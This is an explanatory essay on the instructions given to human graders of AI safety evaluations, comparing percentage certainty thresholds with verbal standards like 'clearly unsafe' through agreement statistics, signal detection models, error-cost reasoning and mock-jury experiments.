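# Numerical thresholds and verbal standards for human graders of AI safety evaluations

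## What graders are asked to decide, and what consistency means

An AI safety evaluation tests how often an AI model produces harmful output. The evaluators send the model a set of prompts, many of them requests it ought to refuse, and record its replies. Each reply then gets a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Other language models now give many of these verdicts, but people, called graders, still give some, and developers use the human verdicts to decide how far to trust the automated ones. Graders judge items, each consisting of one output together with its prompt and any context. The harm policy is the set of written rules that define what counts as unsafe.

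Even a long harm policy can fail to specify how sure a grader must be before marking an item unsafe. Instructions tend to set this threshold with a word, as in "clearly unsafe", but they could use a number, such as "at least 90% sure". Mock-jury experiments have replaced "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a percentage, but no experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of instruction on people who grade AI outputs. Whether a number would make graders more consistent depends partly on what "consistent" means, because researchers use the word for several different things.

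### From a prompt to a score

*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, used a simple version of the task. Each grader saw an item, its risk category and the relevant safety rule, and decided whether the item broke the rule. Ten people judged every item. The label chosen by more than half of them became the human verdict on a response, and a five–five split counted as a tie.

Other teams ask graders for more than a yes or no. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, sorted the replies of speech models into four classes: safe, safe by accident, controversial and unsafe. A reply is safe by accident if the model misunderstood a harmful request and therefore gave a harmless reply. Two graders independently graded each of 250 replies, and a third person settled their disagreements.

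The share of outputs marked unsafe becomes the model's score on the test. Developers also train models on such labels and use them as reward signals (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*). Human verdicts are also used to check automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs in bulk. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a GPT-4o-mini judge to produce every harm rate, so two authors checked it by labelling 200 responses by hand without seeing its labels. The judge matched them on 93%. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, it had passed a response that they called unsafe, so the published harm rates are slightly too low. The two authors had merged their own verdicts into one label per response before the comparison, so the 93% doesn't show how often they disagreed with each other. The check also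 couldn't reveal whether they had drawn the line between safe and unsafe in the wrong place.

### One item, two instructions

In an invented example, the harm policy has a rule that an output is unsafe if it helps the user get into someone else's property without the owner's permission. A user writes that their flatmate is away for the week and that the electricity bill is in the flatmate's filing cabinet, which has no key in it. The model suggests phoning the flatmate, then adds that many manufacturers sell replacement keys by the number on the lock.

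Does this break the rule? The user never mentions permission, though people who share a flat often have it. Ordering a key by its number is help of a sort, but slow and easy to trace. A grader might end up thinking it 80% likely that the output breaks the policy. That 80% is the grader's credence, meaning how probable the grader thinks the claim is. The evaluators can now tell the grader what to do with it in either of two ways:

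- Mark the output unsafe if it is clearly unsafe under the policy. Otherwise mark it safe.
- Mark the output unsafe if you are at least 90% sure that it breaks the policy. Otherwise mark it safe.

The wording with "clearly" is a verbal standard, and the wording with 90% is a numerical threshold. Under the numerical threshold, a grader who is 80% confident that the item is unsafe has to answer "safe". Under the verbal standard, the answer depends on how the grader interprets "clearly". Someone who takes it to mean "a good deal more likely than not" will mark the item unsafe, while someone who takes it to mean "beyond sensible dispute" will not, even if they hold the same view of the filing cabinet.

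However, the number does not help a grader arrive at the 80%. Another grader may assume that flatmates routinely open each other's cabinets and put the chance of a violation at 30%. Oesterling and colleagues identify three sources of disagreement over safety labels: mistakes in carrying out the task, policy wording that leaves room for interpretation, and real differences in values. Their example of loose wording is a ban on "offensive language" that does not specify whether quoting such language in a lesson counts. "Clearly" is loose in a narrower way, because it leaves open how certain a grader must be but does not affect what the rule forbids. A percentage can only make the required certainty more precise.

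Automated judges already use thresholds of this kind. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses three judges, one of which is ShieldGemma, a Google model that gives a probability of violation under each of four policies. The benchmark counts ShieldGemma's verdict as unsafe if any of the four probabilities exceeds 0.5. A program applies such a rule identically every time, but a person first has to find the probability by introspection.

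### How sure and how bad

A numerical threshold sets how sure a grader must be that an output breaks the policy. It is easily confused with a severity cut-off, which is a point on a scale of how bad an output is. A grader can be 99% sure that one output breaks the policy in a trivial way, but only half sure about another that would be very dangerous if its instructions worked.

Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers using Gemini models, distinguishes between how likely content is to be unsafe and how severe it is. For example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would find the slashing worse. The filter it describes blocks content based on probability alone. A related product, described in Google's *Safety and content filters*, gives each piece of content both a probability score and a severity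 score, and either can be high while the other is low. In one sample result, a reply scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for severity.

Human graders in safety evaluations often rate severity rather than probability. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had three people and two automated judges score outputs from 1 to 5, then used a cut-off to turn the scores into a binary "unsafe" label. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) also used a 1-to-5 severity scale, with the same policy for human graders and the automated judge, and found that they agreed more closely once the scores were converted to safe-or-unsafe labels. Some of that gain is automatic, since a 4 and a 5 are different scores but may get the same label. The phrase "clearly unsafe" is also ambiguous here, because a grader can read it as "certainly over the line" or "far over the line".

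Evaluators sometimes choose the cut-off that best reproduces human verdicts. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety for Whom?* for a benchmark of assistants that see from the user's point of view, such as those in smart glasses. They wanted to know whether an assistant understood why a request was harmful, separately from whether it refused. They asked each assistant to name the victim, the mechanism and the consequence of the harm. An automated judge (GPT-4.1) compared the answers with a reference and gave one point for the right victim, two for the mechanism and two for the consequence. A request counted as understood if this harm score reached the cut-off and the assistant had also identified what the user meant to do.

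To set the cut-off, Han and colleagues had three people judge each of 225 responses and treated the majority verdict as correct. They then tried every cut-off from 1 to 5. At 1, the judge accepted 99.3% of the responses that the majority had accepted but rejected only 68.4% of those that the majority had rejected. At 5, the figures were 78.5% and 96.1%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, peaked at 89.4% with a cut-off of 3. A cut-off of 4 gave 89.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Han and colleagues preferred 3 partly because it also brought the overall rate of "understood" verdicts closer to the human rate.

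The score measures how much of the harm an assistant recognised, so the cut-off of 3 out of 5 does not mean 60% sure. It is not strictly a measure of severity either, but it works like a severity cut-off because it marks a point on a scale of degree. Its position depends on the people who voted. If they had set a stricter standard for understanding, a higher cut-off might have won.

### Four meanings of consistency

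The most familiar meaning of consistency is agreement between graders, where different people give the same item the same verdict. Methodologists call this reproducibility. It is one of three kinds of reliability, along with stability and accuracy, that *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff.

Stability is a grader's agreement with their own earlier verdicts. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, describes instability as a coder's inability to repeat the process. The usual test is to mix some old items back into the queue after a few weeks. This costs time and money, and tired graders may relax their standards on the repeat, which then looks like a change of mind. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers who label text should report stability alongside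 agreement between people, and finds that they rarely do. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), which studies hate speech labelling, a task similar to safety grading, starts from the observation that people's judgements seldom stay the same over time. Unstable graders also lower agreement between people, because someone who cannot reproduce their own verdict will not reliably reproduce a colleague's.

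Krippendorff's set does not include responsiveness, because measuring it takes at least two versions of the instruction. If evaluators raise the required certainty from 70% to 95%, graders should mark fewer items unsafe, and if the rate doesn't change, the new instruction has had no visible effect. The jury experiments mainly measured responsiveness.

The last meaning of consistency is that the graders' verdicts match the line the policy's authors intended. This corresponds roughly to accuracy in Krippendorff's set, and testing it requires an outside reference, such as a batch of items the policy's authors have judged themselves. Agreement among graders does not show that their verdicts match the intended line. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement statistics for language data, that graders can agree closely because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased.

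A change to the instructions can improve one of these measures without affecting the others. Suppose two graders judge 100 items under a 70% threshold. Each marks 40 unsafe, and they differ on 20. When the evaluators raise the threshold to 95%, each grader marks only 25 unsafe, but they still differ on 20. The graders are responsive, because their verdicts moved in the right direction, but they still agree on only 80 of the 100 items. Similarly, graders who always mark everything safe would agree perfectly with one another and with their own past verdicts, but would be useless by the other two measures.

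### Measuring agreement

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen graders give the same verdict on the same item. If $N$ graders judge an item, and $u$ of them say "unsafe" while $s$ say "safe", the agreement on that item is

$$P = \frac{u(u-1) + s(s-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

and the figure for the whole evaluation is the average over items. A majority can look more solid than it is. When ten graders split seven to three, the majority label is not in doubt, but two of them picked at random agree only 53% of the time. With just two graders the formula reduces to the share of items on which they match.

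Some matches would happen even if the graders paid no attention to the items. Cohen's kappa, the best known of a family of statistics that allow for this, compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ to be expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of items that the two graders mark unsafe. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

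Suppose two graders judge 100 items, half of them unsafe. They agree that 45 are unsafe and 45 are safe. They disagree on the other 10, and each grader calls five of those unsafe. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each grader marks 50 items unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Suppose the same two graders now label 100 items from a model that rarely gives unsafe responses. They agree that 2 are unsafe and 88 are safe, and again disagree on 10, with each grader marking 5 of those unsafe. Observed agreement is still 0.90. But each grader marks only 7 items unsafe, so two people labeling at random at those rates would agree on 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87 of the items. Kappa falls to 0.03 / 0.13, or about 0.23.

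| Batch | Both "unsafe" | Both "safe" | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the items bad | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Few items bad | 2 | 88 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Statisticians call this drop the kappa paradox, and one response to it is Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two verdicts the estimate is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "unsafe" verdicts, so it shrinks when unsafe items are rare, whereas kappa's estimate grows. In the batch with few bad items the estimate is 0.13, and AC1 is 0.89. Real ratings show the same gap on a smaller scale. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis, one pair of clinicians judging schizoid personality disorder got a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Zec, Soriani and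 colleagues (2017) also argue for AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, using ratings of 57 clinical trials.

This is why Savoldi and colleagues chose AC1 for their speech models. One of their questions was whether the model had understood the request, and the answer was "no" for only 9 of the 250 replies. They described their AC1 of 0.95 on that question as "almost perfect", using a scale of adjectives that Landis and Koch drew up for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using that scale for AC1, because values of the two coefficients are not comparable.

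The low kappa in the invented example does, however, partly reflect real disagreement about which items are unsafe. At least one grader flagged 12 items in that batch, but both graders flagged only 2 of them. That should worry anyone who runs the evaluation to find unsafe outputs, and an AC1 of 0.89 doesn't show it. But kappa is unstable when it depends on so few items. If one grader changed two verdicts to match the other's, one in each direction, kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.39, whereas the same changes in the balanced batch would raise it from 0.80 to 0.84. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with any such coefficient. The four underlying counts are also worth publishing, because readers can use them to calculate raw agreement, kappa and AC1, and to see how many of the matches were on unsafe items.

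## Theory: which part of the disagreement a number can remove

In the filing-cabinet example, graders could disagree because their credences differed or because they required different degrees of certainty. A percentage in the instructions addresses only the second cause, so its effect on agreement depends on how much of the disagreement that cause accounts for.

### The threshold model

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, describes how people make yes-or-no decisions on unclear evidence, such as a blip on a radar screen. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), written at a large technology company, applies it to people who label posts for bullying. A labeller weighs the evidence for and against a violation, and reports a violation if the balance passes an internal threshold. The theory describes only behaviour and does not assume that labellers could state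 their threshold as a number.

With several graders and one item, the model needs three quantities. The assessment spread, $a$, is the standard deviation of the graders' assessments of the item. The threshold spread, $t$, is the standard deviation of their thresholds. The distance $d$ is how far their average assessment lies above their average threshold. A grader says "unsafe" when their own assessment exceeds their own threshold. If assessments and thresholds both follow normal curves and are unrelated to each other, the gap between them is also normal, with mean $d$ and variance $a^2 + t^2$. The chance that a randomly chosen grader says "unsafe" is therefore

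$$p = P(\text{unsafe}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{a^2+t^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. Two graders agree if both say "unsafe" or both say "safe", so pairwise agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

| Distance $d$ | $a=1$, $t=1$ | $a=1$, $t=0$ | $a=2$, $t=1$ | $a=2$, $t=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.733 | 0.560 | 0.573 |
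| 2 | 0.855 | 0.956 | 0.698 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.836 | 0.875 |

When an item is one unit above the average threshold and both spreads equal 1, about 76% of graders call it unsafe, and two graders agree 63.5% of the time. If giving graders a number made them all use the same threshold, the spread of thresholds, $t$, would fall to 0 and agreement would rise to 73.3%. If the graders' assessments are twice as scattered, the same change raises agreement only from 56.0% to 57.3%. For an item exactly at the average threshold, agreement stays at 50% in every column, because each grader is equally likely to call it safe or unsafe. Graders already mostly agree on items far from the threshold, so a number can remove little disagreement there.

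The average gain over a whole batch is smaller than the gain in the best rows. Suppose the items are normally distributed around the threshold, with a standard deviation of 2. Average agreement is then $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho = 4/(4 + a^2 + t^2)$. Reducing the threshold spread $t$ from 1 to 0 raises average agreement from 73% to 80% when $a$ is 1, and from 65% to 67% when $a$ is 2.

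These figures assume that giving graders a number doesn't change their assessments. Graders who have to turn a hunch into a percentage may do it in different ways, which adds to $a$. Agreement depends only on the sum $a^2 + t^2$, so it would stay the same if $a^2$ rose from 1 to 2 while $t$ fell from 1 to 0. A common threshold could even lower agreement if each grader's habits offset each other. For example, some graders may see violations more readily than others but have learned to demand more certainty before reporting one. With a correlation of 0.6 between assessments and thresholds, and both spreads at 1, agreement on the item at distance 1 is 77%. A common threshold would remove the compensating habit and lower agreement to 73%.

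### When the number also moves the line

A new instruction can shift the average threshold as well as narrow the spread. The model can use percentages if each is converted to the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose that graders told to flag what is "clearly unsafe" act, on average, as if they needed to be 70% sure, and that the median grader thinks an item is 94% likely to be unsafe. This puts the item one unit above the average threshold. With both spreads at 1, agreement on it is 63.5%, as before.

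The evaluators now write "at least 90% sure", and every grader applies this exactly. The graders now share one threshold, but it has moved up to within a quarter of a unit of the item. Only about 60% of them now call the item unsafe, and agreement on it falls to 52%. Any threshold above about 79% would have lowered agreement on this item, unless it was well above the item. On an item that the median grader puts at 50%, the same instruction raises agreement from 54% to 82%, because the threshold has moved away from that item. Whether agreement rises overall therefore depends on where the batch's items lie, and an evaluator could improve the agreement figure just by moving the threshold to where there are few items.

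Something similar happens in tests of AI models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts a refusal as a "yes" and an unsafe request as the signal, so it can measure separately how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily it refuses. It reports that changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) mainly affected the readiness to refuse. Human graders may react differently to instructions, but the result illustrates that a change in verdicts need not mean better discrimination.

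Graders may also fail to apply the stated number. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) imagine jurors who consistently undershoot, so that an instruction to convict at 80% certainty leads them to convict at 72%. If every juror undershoots by a tenth of the stated number, the court can ask for 89% to get about 80%. This correction fails if jurors undershoot by different amounts, because they then apply different thresholds despite being given the same number.

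### Telling the two spreads apart

Verdicts alone do not show whether two people differ in assessment or in threshold. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu separated the two among radiologists by also looking at errors. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises their analysis of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients were assigned to radiologists nearly at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of cases. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. They would have missed fewer if radiologists had differed only in threshold, which suggests that they differed in skill.

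Chan and colleagues estimated that equal skill among radiologists would cut the variation in diagnosis rates by 39%, and equal preferences about the two kinds of error would cut it by 29%. When they simulated a single diagnostic threshold for everyone, the variation disappeared but outcomes got worse, because less skilled radiologists had been diagnosing more patients to guard against misses. That threshold was a point in each radiologist's ranking of cases, not a stated probability. Under a rule such as "diagnose if pneumonia is at least 13% likely", a radiologist who knew their readings were unreliable could still diagnose more patients than a more skilled colleague.

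Studies of labelling give mixed evidence on how far people are consistently strict or lenient. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking facts in answers about animal health, had annotators rate how harmful a false claim might be. Their agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.467). A statistical model then estimated each claim's potential for harm separately from each annotator's severity, and the ordering of annotators by severity was highly reproducible, with a reliability of 0.99. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), where annotators coded reports of AI evaluations, general strictness mattered less. For the category of sensitive content, the standard deviation on the model's scale was 0.31 between annotators and 1.50 between items. The 0.31 is more informative, because an item effect that both coders share is not disagreement.

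Neither study isolates the threshold that a percentage would fix. An annotator may be severe because they need little certainty, or because they think more things are harmful. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) model these separately in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. Each rater has one function that turns an item's true severity into perceived severity, and another that turns perceived severity into a score. True severity cannot be observed, so they use the verdicts of either trained raters or the other raters in the crowd instead. For trained raters, they assume that strict guidelines produce a shared perception of severity. An evaluator who adds a percentage to a harm policy would be relying on much the same assumption, since the number affects how graders turn perceived severity into a verdict.

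### Ninety per cent sure of what?

"At least 90% sure" is incomplete until the instruction names the claim the grader should be sure of. The most natural candidate is that the output breaks the policy. A juror's probability concerns a past event that either happened or did not, and most defenders of legal probabilism treat it as a degree of belief based on the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). Graders, by contrast, have the whole output in front of them. They may be unsure of facts, such as whether the user has permission to open the cabinet, or of how the policy's words apply. For the second kind of doubt, the instruction can ask how likely it is that an expert in the policy would rule the output a violation. *Fairness On The Ground* uses such expert rulings as the correct answers when it measures labellers' errors.

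A grader could instead read the number as the probability that the output would cause harm. Working instructions for a nerve agent clearly break almost any policy, but the chance that a particular reader will follow them is tiny, so a grader applying a 90% rule would pass them as safe. The answer also depends on whom the grader has in mind. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators rated AI-generated images for harm to themselves and for harm to others. About 79% gave higher average scores for harm to others, and 11% gave higher scores for harm to themselves. The ratings measured the degree of harm, not its probability, but they show that the same person can judge the same images differently when the question changes slightly.

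The third possible reading is the probability that other graders would call the output unsafe. Many datasets encourage this reading because they record the share of graders who did. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tests an automated moderator on 142,658 comments whose toxicity score is the fraction of human raters who flagged them. A score of 0.7 can come from seven raters in ten who were certain the comment was toxic and three who were certain it was not, so it does not mean that each rater was 70% sure. The study also finds that disagreement among raters and the risk of a wrong decision are almost unrelated, so a moderator needs a different signal for each.

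Asking graders to predict one another's grades might well raise agreement, since they would all be estimating the same thing, the group's opinion. But if every grader is guessing what the others will guess, the policy may no longer affect the grades at all. Pi and colleagues find the same circularity in a jury instruction that defined reasonable doubt as the reasonable doubt of a reasonable man or woman.

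In the flatmate's cabinet case, one person could reasonably judge the output 80% likely to break the policy, 5% likely to lead to a theft and 60% likely to be flagged by a colleague. If the instruction doesn't specify which of these claims the threshold applies to, graders who share a threshold of 70% but apply it to different claims will give different verdicts, even if they agree about everything in the case. The number would then have replaced threshold spread with assessment spread.

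### What the percentage leaves vague

In "clearly unsafe", only "clearly" is about certainty. Barker argues in *Clarity and the Grammar of Skepticism* that "it is clear that" something is so means, roughly, that the publicly available evidence justifies concluding it. Calling something clear therefore reveals which standard of evidence applies, and a percentage can specify that standard instead.

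"Unsafe" is vague in another way. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates this with the word "tall". One model lets the height at which "tall" begins follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm in the example. A man of 180 cm then counts as tall half the time, and a man of 185 cm about 84% of the time. The mathematics is the same as in the threshold model, but here the meaning of the word varies, even if everyone knows the man's height to the millimetre.

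According to one influential view, no investigation could settle whether a borderline tall man is tall, because there is no fact to find. An entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to Charles Sanders Peirce. If it is right, "are you 90% sure that this is unsafe?" has no good answer for a borderline output, however carefully the grader reads it. Other philosophers treat vagueness as a kind of uncertainty or inexact knowledge. *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of clarity* (2010) compares several such accounts and proposes degrees of clarity modelled on signal detection theory. On these accounts, a credence in "unsafe" makes sense even near the border, but two graders who draw the border in different places will still report different credences.

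In either case, the vagueness of "unsafe" counts towards assessment spread, and a percentage does not reduce it. A more exact rule might reduce it, such as one stating that advice on opening a lock is unsafe unless the user says they own the lock.

Disputes over where a category begins are common in related work. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts labelled for hate speech. In a separate set of 950 disputed posts, the annotators had chosen only between "hate speech" and "offensive" in 42.6% of cases. The paper interprets this as disagreement about thresholds. These thresholds concern severity rather than confidence, so two annotators who are both 95% sure of their labels can still disagree about whether an insult amounts to hate.

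### Choosing the number from the cost of mistakes

If evaluators do state a percentage, decision theory offers a way to choose it. A grader can make two mistakes: a false alarm, which marks a safe output unsafe, and a miss, which marks an unsafe output safe. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss, each measured by how much worse it is than the right verdict on the same item. For a grader with credence $q$ that the output is unsafe, saying "unsafe" has an expected cost of $(1-q)F$, and saying "safe" has an expected cost of $qM$. Saying "unsafe" is the cheaper choice when

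$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Lawyers associate the ten-to-one ratio with the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Pi and colleagues collect ratios from other English jurists. Matthew Hale's five to one would give 83%, and John Fortescue's twenty to one would give 95%.

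Safety evaluations may call for the opposite ordering. *Fairness On The Ground* describes a doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, and who should therefore treat anyone with more than a 20% chance of having the disease. An evaluator who thinks a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm should likewise tell graders to mark an output unsafe at 20%, though no ordinary reader would call an output "clearly unsafe" on a one-in-five chance. By the same formula, a 90% threshold makes sense only if one false alarm is as bad as nine misses. Some evaluators may believe that, for example if they use the labels to train a model that already refuses too many harmless requests. Many who write "clearly" have probably never considered how bad they think a false alarm is compared with a miss.

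The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong grade would be, which varies from item to item. Failing to flag usable instructions for a weapon is far worse than failing to flag a crude joke, so one percentage for a whole harm policy will be wrong for part of it. How common unsafe outputs are should affect the grader's credence that an item is unsafe, not the threshold. A grader who knows that violations are rare should start from a lower credence.

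The legal scholar Erik Lillquist makes a similar point in defending vague jury instructions, which he says let jurors adapt the standard to the case. Pi and colleagues reply that jurors who found the right standard for a case would converge on it, but mock jurors differ widely over the same facts. A middle course for graders is to set a separate percentage for each category of harm. Someone still has to decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives in each category, and *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* rightly calls the choice of threshold in content moderation "a contested value judgment".

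The formula also assumes that each verdict leads to a decision about that item. But an evaluation score estimates a rate, and any threshold can distort that estimate. If 100 outputs each have a 30% chance of being unsafe, about 30 of them are unsafe. Graders following a 20% rule would mark all 100 as unsafe, and graders following a 90% rule would mark none.

### A ratio of errors is not a ratio of costs

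DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how well jurors tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. The same threshold can produce any ratio, including one with more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. A 91% threshold therefore need not produce the ratio in Blackstone's remark, which is ten guilty people freed for each innocent person convicted.

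Signal detection theory gives the size of the effect for graders. The invented batches below each contain 1,000 items, and every grader has accurate credences and applies the 91% threshold perfectly. Separation is the distance between the average signals from safe and unsafe items, in standard deviations. The higher it is, the more easily graders can tell safe items from unsafe ones.

| Unsafe items | Separation | Unsafe items missed | Safe items flagged | Misses per false alarm |
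|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 482 | 1.3 | 380 |
| 500 | 3 | 116 | 5.8 | 20 |
| 100 | 3 | 50 | 1.2 | 41 |
| 990 | 1 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.3 |

None of the batches has a ratio of ten to one. Half the items are unsafe in both of the first two rows, but the ratio falls from 380 to 20 because the graders in the second row are better at the task. In the last row, nearly every item is unsafe and the graders are poor at telling safe items from unsafe ones, so they flag almost everything and false alarms outnumber misses.

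Inaccurate probability estimates can distort the ratio of errors further. In Lillquist's invented set of 100 defendants, a 90% threshold leads to 68 wrongful acquittals for one wrongful conviction. Pi and colleagues find his figures strange, since four of the seven defendants whom the jurors think only 5% likely to be guilty are in fact guilty, but they accept that jurors' certainty may not match the true frequency of guilt. They would defend the 91% threshold by reading Blackstone as comparing the social costs of the two errors. DeKay doubted that people who quote such ratios mean costs, but he blamed the wish for a fixed ratio of errors, not probabilistic thresholds themselves.

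An evaluator who wants no more than one false alarm for every ten misses, or the reverse, therefore cannot get that ratio by writing a percentage into the instructions, and has to check a sample of verdicts against expert rulings. The same check can show what threshold the graders are using. Suppose that 10% of the items are unsafe, and that the graders flag 5% of the safe items and miss 30% of the unsafe ones. The method in *Fairness On The Ground* puts their threshold at about 27%, even though they look reluctant to flag anything. The estimate relies on the signals from safe and unsafe items each following a normal curve, and it goes wrong if the batch contains a distinct cluster of ambiguous items.

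## Mock-jury experiments with percentages

Psychologists and lawyers have tested percentages mainly on mock jurors, who read or hear an invented case and give a verdict. American courts use three standards of proof. In most civil suits the plaintiff needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter, and courts apply it to a few civil questions, such as whether to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. A criminal conviction requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". If jurors understand these phrases and the evidence stays the same, plaintiffs should win less often as the standard rises.

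As Pi and colleagues recount, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that the US Supreme Court had found no study comparing all three standards of proof. He thought that analysing how jurors understand them might be "largely an academic exercise". Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton published a study comparing all three, *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), and advocates of percentages in jury instructions still rely on it.

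### Kagehiro and Stanton's experiments

In the first experiment, all mock jurors considered the same facts, and each received one of six instructions. Three defined a standard in legal language that Kagehiro and Stanton took from California's jury instructions and the *Addington* judgment. The other three gave a probability of 51% for preponderance, 71% for clear and convincing evidence, and 91% for reasonable doubt. Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio also implies a 91% threshold. The second experiment repeated the comparison and added groups that received both the legal definition and the percentage. The table gives the share of jurors in each group who found for the plaintiff.

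| Experiment and instruction | Preponderance (51%) | Clear and convincing (71%) | Reasonable doubt (91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, legal wording | 31% | 38% | 43% |
| 1, percentage | 66% | 52% | 31% |
| 2, legal wording | 59% | 43% | 41% |
| 2, percentage | 64% | 48% | 36% |
| 2, both | 48% | 34% | 39% |

When the standard of proof was stated in legal wording, jurors in the first experiment found for the plaintiff more often as the standard became stricter, the reverse of what the law intends. The differences were not statistically significant, so the wording may have had no effect. When the standard was stated as a percentage, the share of verdicts for the plaintiff fell from 66% to 31% as it became stricter.

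Legal wording did better in the second experiment, where the plaintiff's share fell by 18 points between the lowest and the highest standard, compared with 28 points for percentages. These gaps are hard to judge without large groups, and the defence lawyer Michael Cicchini, in the blog post *Is Reasonable Doubt Self-Defining?* (2018), criticises earlier studies of the three standards for using small and unrepresentative samples. With 40 people per group, for example, two groups could easily differ by up to about 21 points by chance. Chance could then easily explain the 18-point fall, but not the 28-point fall or the 35-point fall in the first experiment.

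In the third experiment, people rated the definitions side by side. Someone may rank several standards correctly when seeing them together and still be unable to apply one alone. Graders have the harder task, because a harm policy normally gives them only one standard.

Plaintiffs also won less often under the strictest standard when it was stated as 91% rather than as "reasonable doubt". Their share of verdicts fell from 43% to 31% in the first experiment and from 41% to 36% in the second. An evaluator who replaced "clearly unsafe" with "at least 90% sure" might similarly see a model's unsafe rate fall when the model had not changed, and the new scores would then not be comparable with the old ones.

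### Agreement within each group

The fall in plaintiffs' verdicts under stricter percentages is responsiveness, not agreement, although Pi and colleagues call it an improvement in "juror consistency".

Pairwise agreement, calculated from the published verdict rates, is again $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is now the share of a group that found for the plaintiff. Averaged over the three standards, agreement in the first experiment was 53.7% with legal wording and 54.1% with percentages. In the second experiment it was 51.4% with legal wording, 52.6% with percentages and 52.5% with both. On this calculation, percentages barely increased agreement, which would be 50% if jurors tossed coins.

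In the first experiment, agreement was highest, at 57%, in the groups given the loosest standard (preponderance, stated in words) and the strictest (the 91% rule). In both groups, 31% of jurors found for the plaintiff. With only one case, agreement depends entirely on how lopsided the verdicts are, whatever the cause. Kappa doesn't help, because the chance agreement calculated from the verdict rate in a single case is also $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which makes kappa zero by construction.

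The verdict rates give an idea of how differently the jurors saw the case. If everyone in the percentage groups of the first experiment applied the stated number exactly, 66% of jurors thought the plaintiff's claim at least 51% likely, so about a third put it below 51%, and 31% thought it at least 91% likely. In the threshold model, a median credence of 73% and an assessment spread of 1.45 reproduce all three rates to within a percentage point. This is a weak test, because the model has two adjustable quantities and only three rates to match. The spread would be smaller if some jurors had misapplied the number.

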